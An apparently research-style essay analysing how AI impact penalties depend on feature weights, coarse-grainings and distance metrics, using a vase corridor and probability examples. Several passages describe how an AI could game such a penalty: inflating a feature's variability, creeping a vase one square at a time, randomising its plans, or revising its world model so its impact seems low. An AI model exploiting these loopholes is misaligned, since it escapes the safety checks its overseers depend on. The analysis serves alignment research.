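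Features with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the result. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) imagines a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the total score. If the dean rescales all three to have the same variance, but teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, publications have much less influence than the other two. Their squared correlation with the total is about 0.23, against 0.66 for each of the others. In an impact measure, features that tend to change together would dominate the scores in the same way.

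### Dividing by normal variability

The standard way to remove units is to divide each change by how much the feature normally varies. If a crate's position normally varies by 200 metres, a move of 400 metres scores 2. The score is the same in kilometres, because 0.4 divided by 0.2 is also 2. In the earlier notation, the weight wᵢ becomes 1/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the normal variation of feature i.

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, use a version of this to train agents in small grid worlds. They divide a common penalty strength by each variable's range, so that the greatest possible change in any variable incurs the same penalty. In a world with fragile plants, agents trained this way learned to leave the plants alone, even though they earned reward only for gathering resources and reaching a corner. But giving every variable the same maximum penalty is itself a judgement.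 In another of their worlds, an agent gets muddy while fetching treasure and then dirties the clean squares it walks across. Their rule penalises being muddy as heavily as dirtying every square on the floor. A designer who disagrees needs some other source of weights, such as the human feedback that Krakovna and colleagues suggest for their own measure.

"Normal variation" can also be measured in several ways. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) describes scaling by the standard deviation, the range, and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values). For example, a drainage channel might be dry on 99 days in 100 and hold 100 centimetres of water on the other, while a tank is empty on half of all days and holds 30 centimetres on the rest. One action raises the water level in the channel by 30 centimetres, and another raises the level in the tank by 20.

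| Divide by | Channel | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| range | 30/100 = 0.3 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| standard deviation | 30/9.95 = 3.0 | 20/15 = 1.3 |
| interquartile range | 30/0, undefined | 20/30 = 0.67 |

The tank ranks first when changes are divided by the range, but the channel does when they are divided by the standard deviation. Statisticians who group data into clusters have disagreed for decades about which to use. *Pooled variable scaling for cluster analysis* (2019) points out that both tend to be large for the most informative variables, so dividing by either can reduce those variables' influence.

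Whichever version designers pick, the quantities that normally vary least will count most. Climate scientists use this effect deliberately. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines a signal-to-noise ratio as the change in temperature divided by the size of year-to-year variations. The far north has warmed most in degrees, but the IPCC notes that warming is also apparent in the tropics, because temperatures there normally vary little. A good argument for counting this way is that crops and animals are used to the normal swings of their own climate, so a change within those swings is less likely to harm them.

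The argument is weaker for other features. If the temperature of Venus normally varies by a tenth of a degree and the yearly number of deaths worldwide by a million, then warming Venus by one degree scores 10 and killing ten people scores 0.00001. Dividing by normal variation therefore amounts to choosing Armstrong's low-impact designer over the one who worries about side effects. Recording deaths place by place does not help much, because ten extra deaths would score 5 in a village where the yearly number varies by 2 but 0.02 in a city where it varies by 500.

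The Mahalanobis distance removes units too, and it largely avoids counting near-duplicate features twice, but it gives great weight to changes that break the usual correlations between features. Suppose two thermometers in a city each have a standard deviation of one degree, and their readings have a correlation of 0.98. Warming the whole city by one degree scores 1.0, hardly more than it would with one thermometer. Putting a lamp beside one thermometer, so that it alone reads a degree higher, scores 5.0.

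### The choice of period

Someone also has to decide which years count as normal. Climatologists usually use a 30-year period. *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies* (2025) quotes the World Meteorological Organization's explanation that only 30 years of data were available when it first recommended that length. The US weather agency also publishes 15-year normals.

The choice of weights can create changes that never happened. Suppose one region gets 1 unit of rain a year and another gets 2, and then they swap. The total stays the same. But if each region's rain is divided by its own earlier average, the new figures are 2 and 0.5, and their mean has risen from 1 to 1.25. *Have precipitation extremes and annual totals been increasing in the world's dry regions over the last 60 years?* (2016) found an error of this kind in a study that used 1951–1980 as its reference period. This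 error, together with using the same years to select the dry regions, exaggerated the upward trend in those regions' total rainfall by 40.3%.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar problem. Sippel demonstrates it in *How to quantify changes in climate extremes without inducing artefacts?* with simulated temperatures from an unchanging climate. Values more than two standard deviations above average were 48.2% more common outside a 30-year reference period than inside it, because the average and standard deviation were calculated from the reference years and so fit those years better than any others. Shorter reference periods make the error larger.

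An impact measure compares two outcomes with each other, so an error in a feature's estimated average cancels out, but an error in its estimated standard deviation does not. With 30 independent readings from a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%, which seems tolerable for one feature. But among a million unrelated features, at least one is likely to have an estimate less than half the true value, and so get more than double its proper weight.

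Designers could keep the estimates of normal variation current by moving the reference period forward, as climatologists do. But an AI that made a feature fluctuate more would then raise the estimate for that feature, and its later changes to the feature would count less.

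## Resolution and gerrymandered coarse-grainings

After choosing the features and their weights, designers still have to decide how small a change must be for the measure to ignore it. A measure that ignores nothing is useless, because if the state includes the position of every particle, every action changes nearly all of it. *Low impact* points out that even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert tiny forces on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of the approach. Shifting the US president's atoms slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been hardly matters, while wiping out humanity matters a great deal, yet both rearrange particles everywhere, and the differences grow with time.

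Their set-up compares the probability of each possible world given that the AI came on with its probability given that the AI did not. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so every completely described world has probability zero under one of these two conditions, and the two distributions never overlap. Their total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is therefore 1, its maximum. This is true whatever the AI does after coming on, even if it sits idle. The penalty is then a constant, so the AI acts as if it had none, however large μ is.

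*low impact* also points out that during training an AI may have a rough model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty will seem to work. If the AI later learns enough physics to see that every action affects everything, the penalty will stop distinguishing between actions, perhaps when the AI is already too clever for anyone to shut down.

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to group worlds that agree on every recorded variable into cells, and to compare those cells instead of single worlds. This division is called a coarse-graining. A world with the AI on can then share a cell with a world with the AI off. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs to estimate the probabilities. The variables also don't have to mean exactly what their names suggest. For example, the closing number of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as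 whatever signal arrives on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise, which would still place that world in a cell.

So only the boundaries between cells matter, and a coarse-graining with few cells may not give a useful measure. Asking only whether the AI is on divides all possible worlds into two cells, but every action still scores 1, just as it does when the features are the positions of all the particles.

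### Bins in the corridor

We can divide the corridor's 20 squares into bins, count the vases in each bin, and add up the absolute differences from the baseline counts (the L1 distance). We vary only the bins and keep the features, weights and metric the same.

| Bins | NUDGE | CARRY | SHIFT | SWAP | BREAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single squares | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| two squares (1–2, 3–4, …) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
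| two squares, moved along by one (1, 2–3, 4–5, …) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| five squares | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| the whole corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With single squares, NUDGE scores 8 because it empties four squares and fills four others, while CARRY scores 2 because it empties one and fills one. With bins of two squares, every vase that NUDGE moves stays inside its own bin, so NUDGE scores 0. CARRY still scores 2, which is now the higher score.

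Wider bins can give a higher score. NUDGE's score rises back to 2 when the bins grow from two squares to five, because the five-square bins have a boundary between squares 5 and 6 that the two-square bins don't, and one of the vases crosses it. A score cannot rise when each wider bin consists of whole narrower ones, as ten-square bins consist of two-square bins, but five-square bins can't be built from whole two-square bins.

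The position of the bins matters as well as their width. If the two-square bins start one square later, so that square 1 is on its own, NUDGE goes from 0 to 2 and ties with CARRY. The middle bins each lose one vase and gain another, so only the counts in the two end bins change. It is hard to see why a designer would prefer one starting square to the next.

BREAK scores 1 at every resolution in the table because it reduces the total number of vases by one, wherever the boundaries are. Destroying a vase therefore ranks below carrying it down the corridor at all but the coarsest resolution, where BREAK is the only action with a nonzero score.

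Rounding has the same fault. If the measure rounds air pressure down to multiples of ten, a rise from 1,000.1 to 1,009.9 hectopascals counts as nothing and a rise from 1,009.9 to 1,010.1 counts as ten. A designer could avoid boundaries by ignoring all differences below a certain size. For example, a measure that adds up how far the vases travel, but ignores any move of less than two squares, gives NUDGE 0 and CARRY 13. But small differences accumulate. Suppose the baseline is what would have happened had the AI skipped only its latest action. The AI can then take the vase from square 7 to square 20 in thirteen moves of one square each without incurring a penalty.

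### Merging cells

A coarse-graining is gerrymandered if someone has drawn its boundaries to hide or exaggerate a particular change, just as politicians gerrymander electoral districts to get a particular result. In an extreme case in the corridor, squares 7 and 20 share one cell and each of the other 18 has its own. CARRY then scores 0 and NUDGE still scores 8, although 19 cells for 20 squares is nearly the finest resolution possible.

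With probabilities, we can calculate exactly how much a gerrymander can hide. Suppose the world can end in one of three states, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the AI does nothing. Action A changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and action B changes them to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. There are five ways to sort three states into cells, and the table gives the total variation for each.

| Cells | Action A | Action B |
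|---|---|---|
| all three states separate | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| first and third merged | 0 | 0.2 |
| first and second merged | 0.3 | 0 |
| second and third merged | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| all three merged | 0 | 0 |

Action A moves 0.3 of probability from the first state to the third. Merging those two states puts the loss and the gain in the same cell, where they cancel, so A goes from having the greater impact to having none.

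Because of the same cancellation, merging states into one cell can only lower the total variation or leave it unchanged. Suppose the states in a cell that became more likely gained a total probability of g, and those that became less likely lost a total of l. These states contribute (g + l)/2 to the total variation if they are kept separate and |g − l|/2 if they are merged. The difference is the smaller of g and l, which is never negative. If all states are in one cell, g equals l because the probabilities still add up to 1, so the score is 0.

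But for any action, some division into just two cells keeps the full value. One cell contains every state that became more likely and the other contains the rest, so no gain shares a cell with a loss. Lecture notes by Shantanam (2010) prove the equivalent result that total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For action A, that event is ending up in the third state, which has a probability of 0.5 with the action and 0.2 without it. Merging the first and second states keeps the full value for A but hides B completely. The number of cells is therefore a poor guide to what a coarse-graining hides.

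The effect persists under other standard ways of comparing distributions. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives the general principle, the data-processing inequality, that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. In *On a Gel'fand-Yaglom-Peres theorem for f-divergences*, Gilardoni (2009) proves that merging states never raises any f-divergence, a large family of measures that includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gilardoni also proves that dividing the states into enough well-chosen cells brings any of these measures as close as one likes to its full value.

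No choice of boundaries can raise an action's total variation above its value at the finest grain, so a coarse-graining can exaggerate one action's impact only relative to another's. Someone who wants B to look worse than A has to hide some of A's change, for example by merging the first and third states.

Designers can make the same mistakes without meaning to. Armstrong warned in 2012 that a set of measurements might group together worlds that people consider very different, or separate worlds that they consider practically the same. Either mistake would spoil the measure. The suggested measurements included every country's GDP and the number of funny cat pictures viewed each minute, and in theory an AI could take over the cosmos without changing either by much. Splitting cells makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, and merging them does the opposite.

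### How many variables to record

Armstrong and Levinstein lean towards splitting. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables and easily exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. They expect that, as a result, high-impact plans that avoid the penalty will rapidly become harder for the AI to find, since such a plan would have to satisfy every constraint at once.

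With the formula they suggest, in which R is the largest gap in any single cell's probability, adding variables can instead reduce the penalty. Suppose the designers record 30 unrelated yes-or-no variables, each with even odds. One of them is whether a dam will hold through the winter, and the AI makes sure that it fails. If the dam were the only variable, the probability of failure would rise from 0.5 to 1, and R would be 0.5. With all 30 variables, there are about a billion cells, each with a probability of 2⁻³⁰. The AI's action doubles the probability of half the cells and reduces the other half to zero, so R is only 2⁻³⁰. Recording 29 variables unrelated to the dam has cut the penalty for destroying it by a factor of over 500 million. The formula would still give a large penalty to an AI that controlled everything, because such an AI could put nearly all the probability into one cell,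 but the penalty for destroying the dam would be negligible.

Total variation avoids this fault because adding a variable splits cells, and splitting never lowers the total variation. The dam counts for 0.5 no matter how many other variables the designers record. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that softer versions of their formula could work as well, and this seems a good reason to prefer one.

But a long list then brings back the fundamental challenge. Suppose an action shifts the odds of each recorded variable from 50% to 51%, and the variables are independent. With one variable, the total variation is 0.01. With 10,000 it is about 0.68, more than the AI gets for destroying the dam, and with a million it is practically 1. A slight tilt in a million coin tosses is easy to detect from the total number of heads, though not from any one toss. With the millions of variables that Armstrong and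 Levinstein have in mind, total variation could give a faint change in everything practically the highest possible score.

### Fixing the cells in advance

Designers can guard against deliberate gerrymandering by fixing the cells before anyone knows which actions the AI will consider. This would stop someone from joining squares 7 and 20 to get CARRY approved, but the AI could still look for actions that score low with the fixed cells. If the designers sort n states into k cells, there are n − k independent ways of shifting probability between states without changing the score. With three states and two cells there is one, and action A in the example above uses it. With a complete description of the world and any list of variables that people could write down, nearly all possible shifts would leave the score unchanged. *low impact* predicts that an AI under an imperfect penalty will search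 for such gaps, for instance by finding a plan much like the forbidden one that the penalty doesn't count.

Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set every recorded variable to any value it liked. They intend the cells to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes.

An AI may also have reason to control the world so that it stays in the same cell. *Low impact* describes an AI that sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions will not disturb the weather again. Finer cells make this problem worse because they give the AI more small deviations to correct.

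Fixed cells can also stop making sense to the AI. If the designers define them in terms of atoms and the AI concludes that there are really only quarks, *low impact* notes that the measure might return zero from then on. Naiff and Goel say that the concept of low impact could "splinter" when an AI refines its model of the world. They suggest using human ratings to teach the AI about impact late in training, once it has a model of the world, and leaving that model unchanged during this stage. This should help as long as the model stays the same afterwards, but an AI that keeps learning after release could still change its model so much that the concept it was taught no longer fits. Naiff and Goel also point out that an AI that calculates its own impact has an incentive to adjust its model until it believes its impact is low.

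### Simple boundaries and "grue"

Joining square 7 to square 20 looks like cheating, because no one would group the squares that way without a motive. A rule that favoured simple boundaries would exclude it, but would not settle whether bins of two should start from square 1 or square 2, since both groupings are equally simple. The effect of a simple rule also depends on units. Rounding down to whole numbers is about as simple as a rule can be, and it turns a rise in pressure from 1,002.3 to 1,005.6 hectopascals into a change of 3. In inches of mercury, which American weather forecasts use, both readings round down to 29, so the rise does not register.

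Goodman's word "grue" shows that the dependence on language goes deeper than this. An object is grue if it is green and has been observed before a certain time, or if it is blue and has not been observed by then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so past experience seems to support the prediction that the next one will be grue as strongly as the prediction that it will be green. But an emerald that has not been observed by the chosen time is grue only if it is blue.

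The definition of "grue" joins two conditions with an "or", but this doesn't show that "green" is simpler, because "green" can be defined the same way from "grue" and "bleen". *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university course notes, says that something is green if it is grue and someone has already examined it, or if it is bleen and nobody has. Miller's weather words can also be defined in either direction.

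The same trick produces a gerrymandered cell. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a concept that applies to a world if a certain AI is off and there is no nuclear war, or if the AI is on and there is one. We can call this concept "wace", from "war" and "peace".

| World | Is there a war? | Is there wace? |
|---|---|---|
| AI off, no war (baseline) | no | yes |
| AI on, no war | no | no |
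| AI on, war | yes | yes |

A measure that records war penalises the AI for starting one, while a measure that records wace penalises it for keeping the peace. Here too, one can define "war" in terms of "wace". Armstrong and Levinstein would like to exclude concepts like wace but report that there is no easy way to tell them from natural ones.

One possible solution is to measure a description's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for very long descriptions. But the definition of "wace" is only about one clause longer than that of "war", and the translation consists of that clause, so the choice of language can still decide which of the two is simpler.

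A more promising test compares the evidence people need to detect each feature. Armstrong's post *green emeralds grue diamonds* observes that people can tell whether an object is green without knowing the time, but can hardly ever tell whether it is "currently grue" (green at some times of day and blue at others) without knowing either the time or the colour. Similarly, someone can learn from a radio report that there is a war without learning anything about the AI, but nobody learns that there is wace without knowing about both the war and the AI.

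Armstrong later gave the idea a formula. For a feature and a condition, here war and the AI being on, the quantity to watch is

P(on, war) × P(off, no war) ÷ [P(on, no war) × P(off, war)]

and the feature is natural, relative to the condition, if new evidence leaves this quantity unchanged. Suppose all four combinations start out equally likely, so that the quantity is 1, and then a report arrives that is four times as likely if there is a war. The two combinations with a war now have a probability of 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each, and the quantity is (0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4), which is still 1. For wace the same report gives (0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1), which is 16. The test rejects wace, and it does so without counting words.

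The test's results, however, depend on the world in which people apply it. *green emeralds grue diamonds* describes a planet with several green suns that are always visible and a blue one that rises and sets. Diamonds there glow green until the blue sun rises and then glow blue. The inhabitants have an everyday word for this property and can check for it at any hour by testing hardness. The post also warns that a powerful AI could hide everything in boxes, smash the clocks and install bleen detectors everywhere, after which "bleen" would pass the test and "blue" would fail it. Designers who rely on the test should therefore apply it once, before they turn the AI on, and keep the result.

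Other answers depend less on local circumstances. Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, proposes that natural categories are the ones that best serve a wide range of agents with different aims and abilities, including agents very unlike people. Wace would presumably fail this test, since hardly any agent has a use for it. So would the difference between the family urn and the other three vases, which matters only to the family. *The New Riddle of Induction*, a forum post, argues that there is a neutral perspective on colour words, and that an agent can be fairly confident, though never certain, of having it. If this argument carries over from colours to whole worlds, designers could be fairly confident that "war" is the better feature, but the argument would not settle where their bins should start.

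### Using many coarse-grainings at once

If no single coarse-graining is trustworthy, the measure could combine scores from many of them. Taking the highest score under any coarse-graining would stop anyone from hiding a change by merging cells, but it would also give every action in Armstrong and Levinstein's set-up a score of 1, because total variation is highest at the finest grain, where it is 1 for all of them. Allowing only very coarse divisions wouldn't help, since a division into just two cells can reach the same value. Taking the lowest score would give every action 0, because that is always the score when everything is in one cell.

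Averaging over every starting position of the bins does better, at least against accidents of position. With bins two squares wide, NUDGE scores 0 or 2 depending on where the bins start, for an average of 1, while CARRY scores 2 either way. The designer no longer has to decide where the bins start, but still has to decide how wide they are. NUDGE averages 8 with bins of one square, 1 with bins of two, about 2.7 with bins of three and 1 with bins of four, while CARRY averages 2 at each width. The order of the two actions therefore reverses each time the width increases by one square, because the vases stand two squares apart and line up with bins of even width but not odd.

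A designer could average over widths too, but choosing which coarse-grainings to include would in effect be choosing a resolution. Suppose one designer uses all 20 widths from one square to the whole corridor, with the bins always starting from square 1. NUDGE then averages 0.7 and CARRY 1.9. Another designer uses every possible way of cutting the corridor into unbroken stretches, which gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways because there are 19 places to cut. NUDGE now averages 3.1 and CARRY 2.0. The second collection favours finer resolutions, even though it looks more neutral, because cutting at each place half the time makes the typical stretch only about two squares long, while most of the widths from 1 to 20 are far greater.

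## Metrics: how the differences are combined into one number

With the features, weights and resolution fixed, each action produces a list of differences from the baseline, and the metric turns that list into one number. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the recorded values after the action and y₁, …, yₙ for the baseline values, with any weights already multiplied in. Three common metrics compare the two lists entry by entry:

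Hamming distance = the number of entries for which xᵢ ≠ yᵢ

L1 distance = |x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|

maximum = the largest of |x₁ − y₁|, …, |xₙ − yₙ|

The Hamming distance counts the entries that change, however slightly. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, so one big change can count as much as many small ones. The maximum is the size of the largest change, so smaller changes elsewhere don't affect it.

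The earth mover's distance also depends on how far apart the entries are. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, picture one arrangement as piles of earth and the other as holes, and look for the least work that fills the holes. If fᵢⱼ is the amount of earth that goes from place i to place j, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit between them, then

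earth mover's distance = the smallest possible sum of fᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ over all i and j

where the plan has to use up every pile and fill every hole. The distance is large when a lot of material has to travel a long way.

A shortcut for a single row of squares is to count the vases on each square and to its left, before and after the action, and add up the differences between the two counts. CARRY lowers the count by one for each of squares 7 to 19, so it scores 13.

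### The corridor under each metric

The first three rows of the table use only a record of which squares have a vase, while the last three use the square of each labelled vase.

| Metric | NUDGE | CARRY | SHIFT | SWAP | BREAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, over squares | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| maximum, over squares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| earth mover's, over squares | 4 | 13 | 16 | 0 | no score yet |
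| Hamming, over labelled vases | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| L1, over labelled vases | 4 | 13 | 16 | 12 | no score |
| maximum, over labelled vases | 1 | 13 | 4 | 6 | no score |

(The L1 distance over squares would be the same as the Hamming distance, since each square holds either one vase or none.)

NUDGE has the greatest impact under the Hamming distance over squares, but a smaller impact than both SHIFT and CARRY under the earth mover's distance, computed from the same record. Rubner and colleagues found the same problem with images. In their example of two pairs of grey-level histograms, the L1 distance is 2 for the pair that looks more alike and 1 for the pair that looks less alike. An entry-by-entry metric does not reflect that neighbouring shades of grey, or neighbouring squares, are nearly the same.

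With labelled vases, CARRY ranks last under the Hamming distance and first under the maximum. SHIFT scores 16 to CARRY's 13 under L1, but 4 to CARRY's 13 under the maximum. L1 and the maximum are the two ends of a family, the Minkowski distances, which raise each difference to a power r, add the results and take the r-th root. L1 has r = 1, and the maximum is the limit as r grows. SHIFT scores higher than CARRY only when r is below about 1.18. At r = 2, ordinary straight-line distance, the scores are 13 for CARRY, 8.5 for SWAP, 8 for SHIFT and 2 for NUDGE.

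The metrics also give an AI different incentives once it has made its first change. Under the Hamming distance over labelled vases, moving a vase one square adds the same penalty as moving it nineteen, so an AI that has to move a vase slightly has no reason to keep the move short. Under the maximum, an AI that has carried one vase 13 squares can move the other three by up to 13 squares each without increasing the penalty. Under L1, every additional square increases the penalty. This seems the safest of the three, although a great many trivial changes can outweigh a serious one.

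### The cost of transport

The earth mover's distance seems the most sensible choice for the corridor, but using it requires further choices, such as how to set the cost cᵢⱼ. The table above uses the number of squares, so moving a vase twice as far doubles the cost. Rubner and colleagues tried a cost that levels off at 1 as the distance grows, so that a few very different colours wouldn't dominate the comparison of two otherwise similar images. For their main collection of 20,000 photographs they went back to the plain distance, because it found more of the relevant images. They started from a scale of colour differences that psychologists had built by experiment, and a designer of an impact measure would need something similar for vases, air pressure and share prices.

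In *SafeLife 1.0*, a benchmark for side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) use a penalty of tanh(distance/5), which also levels off at 1, and a penalty of 1 for each missing or extra object. They call the measure "somewhat ad hoc". The 5 sets the distance at which the first penalty starts to level off, and the table shows what happens in the corridor if it changes.

| Cost of moving a vase | NUDGE | CARRY | SHIFT | SWAP | BREAK |
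|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(distance/1) | 3.05 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| tanh(distance/5) | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| tanh(distance/20) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |

NUDGE ranks first with a scale of 1, but above only SWAP with a scale of 5 or 20. BREAK ranks first with a scale of 20. So the scale works like a resolution, even though there are no bins.

The score for SHIFT shows another effect of a cost that levels off. The AI moved each vase by four squares, which would cost 4 × tanh(4/5) = 2.66. But the metric uses the plan with the lowest total cost that produces the same final arrangement, even though the AI didn't carry out that plan. The plan leaves the vases on squares 5 and 7 where they are, moves the one on square 3 to square 9, and moves the one on square 1 to square 11, for a cost of tanh(6/5) + tanh(10/5) = 1.80.

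In the extreme case, where every move counts as 1 however short it is, the earth mover's distance between two probability distributions equals the total variation, as *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes. In the corridor, this gives NUDGE 4, SHIFT 2 and CARRY 1, which are half their Hamming distances over squares. A designer who switches from the Hamming distance to the earth mover's distance is therefore changing how much a short move counts.

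### The price of a missing vase

BREAK has no score in the first table because optimal transport requires equal totals, and the baseline has four vases while the result has three. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls this requirement a major bottleneck of the method.

Rubner and colleagues avoid this problem by moving only as much as the smaller arrangement contains and dividing the work by the amount moved. This suits image search, where something may be hiding part of an object. It works badly as an impact measure, because the three vases that survive BREAK have not moved, so BREAK scores 0. Smashing three vases and leaving the fourth alone also scores 0, while CARRY scores 13/4 = 3.25. An AI with the goal of emptying square 7 would therefore have a reason to break the vase instead of carrying it away.

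*A Linear Time Histogram Metric for Improved SIFT Matching*, by Pele and Werman, modifies the earth mover's distance by adding a penalty for units left unmatched when one arrangement has more than the other. In one example, arrangement A has one unit in the first place and none in the second, while arrangement B has one in the first and seven in the second. The original distance between them is 0, and the modified distance is 7.

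If a missing vase counts as much as carrying a vase p squares, BREAK scores p. It ranks above CARRY when p is more than 13 and below it when p is less than 13. Like a weight, p sets how much one kind of change counts relative to another. The choice of p depends on how far down the corridor the owner would let someone carry one vase to save another from being smashed, which has little to do with geometry.

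Requiring the distance to be a true metric narrows the choice of penalty a little. Pele and Werman prove that their distance is a metric if the penalty p is at least half the longest distance. In a corridor of 20 squares, the longest distance is 19, so p must be at least 9.5. Otherwise a detour could be shorter than the direct route, which a metric doesn't allow. Moving a lone vase from square 1 to square 20 is a distance of 19, while going by way of an empty corridor adds p for removing the vase and p for putting one back, so 2p has to be at least 19. Penalties of 10 and 14 both meet this condition, but they rank CARRY and BREAK in opposite orders.

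Another version lets the plan remove a vase in one place and create one in another, with a penalty p for each removal or creation, whenever that adds less to the score than carrying the vase. *Linear Optimal Partial Transport Embedding* (2023) explains that the best plan then never moves anything if the move would add more than 2p. The penalty therefore affects the scores of even those actions that break nothing. With p = 10, SHIFT scores 16, CARRY 13 and NUDGE 4. With p = 0.75, NUDGE still scores 4, but SHIFT scores 3 and CARRY 1.5, because removing and recreating a vase adds only 1.5 however far apart the two squares are.

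The penalty per vase can also vary. *Existence, Equivalence, and Convergence of Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) describes several ways to penalize created and removed material, including a quadratic penalty. If the penalty grows with the square of the number of missing vases, breaking all four adds sixteen times as much to the total as breaking one, compared with four times as much under a fixed penalty per vase.

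Designers who avoid the earth mover's distance still set a penalty for missing units, without noticing. Pele and Werman show that their distance becomes the L1 distance if every move counts as 2 and the penalty for a missing unit is 1. This gives NUDGE 8, SHIFT 4, CARRY 2 and BREAK 1, as in the first row of the corridor table. Counting changed squares therefore treats a broken vase as half as important as a vase moved by one square. Wainwright and Eckersley chose their penalty so that creating an object would count the same as bringing one from very far away, which is why BREAK and CARRY nearly tie at 1.00 and 0.99. With a penalty of 2, BREAK would come first, ahead of SHIFT at 1.80.

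### Largest gap or total variation

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the entries in the two lists are the probabilities of cells, and the same choice of metric comes up. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using the maximum, so their penalty is the largest gap in any cell's probability. Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposed summing or integrating the gaps over all cells, which gives the L1 distance (twice the total variation).

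Suppose that without the AI the world would end up in one of 1,000 cells, each with a probability of 0.001. The action REPLACE spreads all of this probability evenly over 1,000 other cells. The action BOOST raises the probability of one cell from 0.001 to 0.011 and takes the extra 0.01 evenly from the other 999.

| Action | Largest gap | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| REPLACE | 0.001 | 1 |
| BOOST | 0.01 | 0.01 |

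REPLACE makes every outcome that was possible without the AI impossible. Total variation gives it the highest possible score, a hundred times that of BOOST, but the largest gap gives it only a tenth of BOOST's score, because the change is spread over 2,000 cells, none of which changes by more than 0.001.

Adding variables makes this worse, as it did for the dam. The gap between two probabilities can't be larger than the larger of the two, so R can't exceed the probability of the most likely cell. That probability falls as new variables split the cells. Adding ten unrelated yes-or-no variables with even odds cuts the largest gap for REPLACE from 0.001 to about 0.000001, while the total variation stays at 1.

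The Minkowski family shows how soft a "softer" version of the maximum would have to be to avoid this. If an extra variable splits every cell into m equal parts, each gap g becomes m gaps of g/m, and the distance is multiplied by

(m × (1/m)^r)^(1/r) = m^(1/r − 1)

The factor is 1/m for the maximum and 1/√m for r = 2, so both scores shrink towards zero as designers add variables. It equals 1 only for r = 1.

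An AI can also keep the maximum small by acting at random. Armstrong and Levinstein expect a powerful AI without constraints to leave the future highly optimised, with the probability concentrated on a few outcomes, and the largest gap would detect that. But suppose such an AI can set every recorded variable and has a million plans that serve its task equally well, each leading to a different cell. If it picks one plan in advance, one cell has a probability of 1 and R is close to 1. If it chooses a plan at random, no cell has a probability above about one in a million, and R is about as small. The total variation is close to 1 in both cases, provided that the cells would have been very unlikely without the AI.

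Naiff and Goel interpret the proposed measure as the expected value of the largest difference in any feature, rather than the largest difference in any cell's probability. This measure has the opposite fault. Take 30 unrelated yes-or-no variables with even odds, and suppose the world with the AI and the world without it are separate random draws. The two worlds will almost certainly differ on at least one variable, so the expected maximum is practically 1 even if the AI has not changed any odds.

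### Small chances of large changes

Total variation also has a weakness, because it doesn't depend on how different the cells are. The score is 1 whether the 1,000 new cells after REPLACE are worlds with slightly higher air pressure or worlds with no atmosphere. The earth mover's distance can distinguish these cases because it multiplies each amount of probability by how far it has to move. The definitions in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) show how the two metrics are related. If one world is drawn from each distribution, and the two draws can be linked in any way, total variation is the smallest achievable probability that the worlds differ, and the earth mover's distance is the smallest achievable average distance between them.

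Suppose the 2,000 cells of the example lie in a row, one step apart. If the original cells and the new ones alternate, REPLACE moves all the probability by one step and scores 1. BOOST, if it favours the cell at the left end, moves 0.01 of the probability by 1,000 steps on average and scores 10. If instead the original cells fill the left half of the row and the new ones the right half, REPLACE scores 1,000 and BOOST scores 5. Which change scores higher depends on the distances between cells, so designers have to choose a metric for states before they can use this metric for probabilities.

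Gibbs and Su also give bounds that show when the two metrics must rank two actions the same way. The earth mover's distance is at least the total variation times the shortest distance between two cells, and at most the total variation times the longest. So if one action's total variation exceeds another's by a factor greater than the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest, its earth mover's distance must also be larger. In the row of 2,000 cells that ratio is 1,999, so a hundredfold difference in total variation doesn't guarantee that the two metrics give the same ranking.

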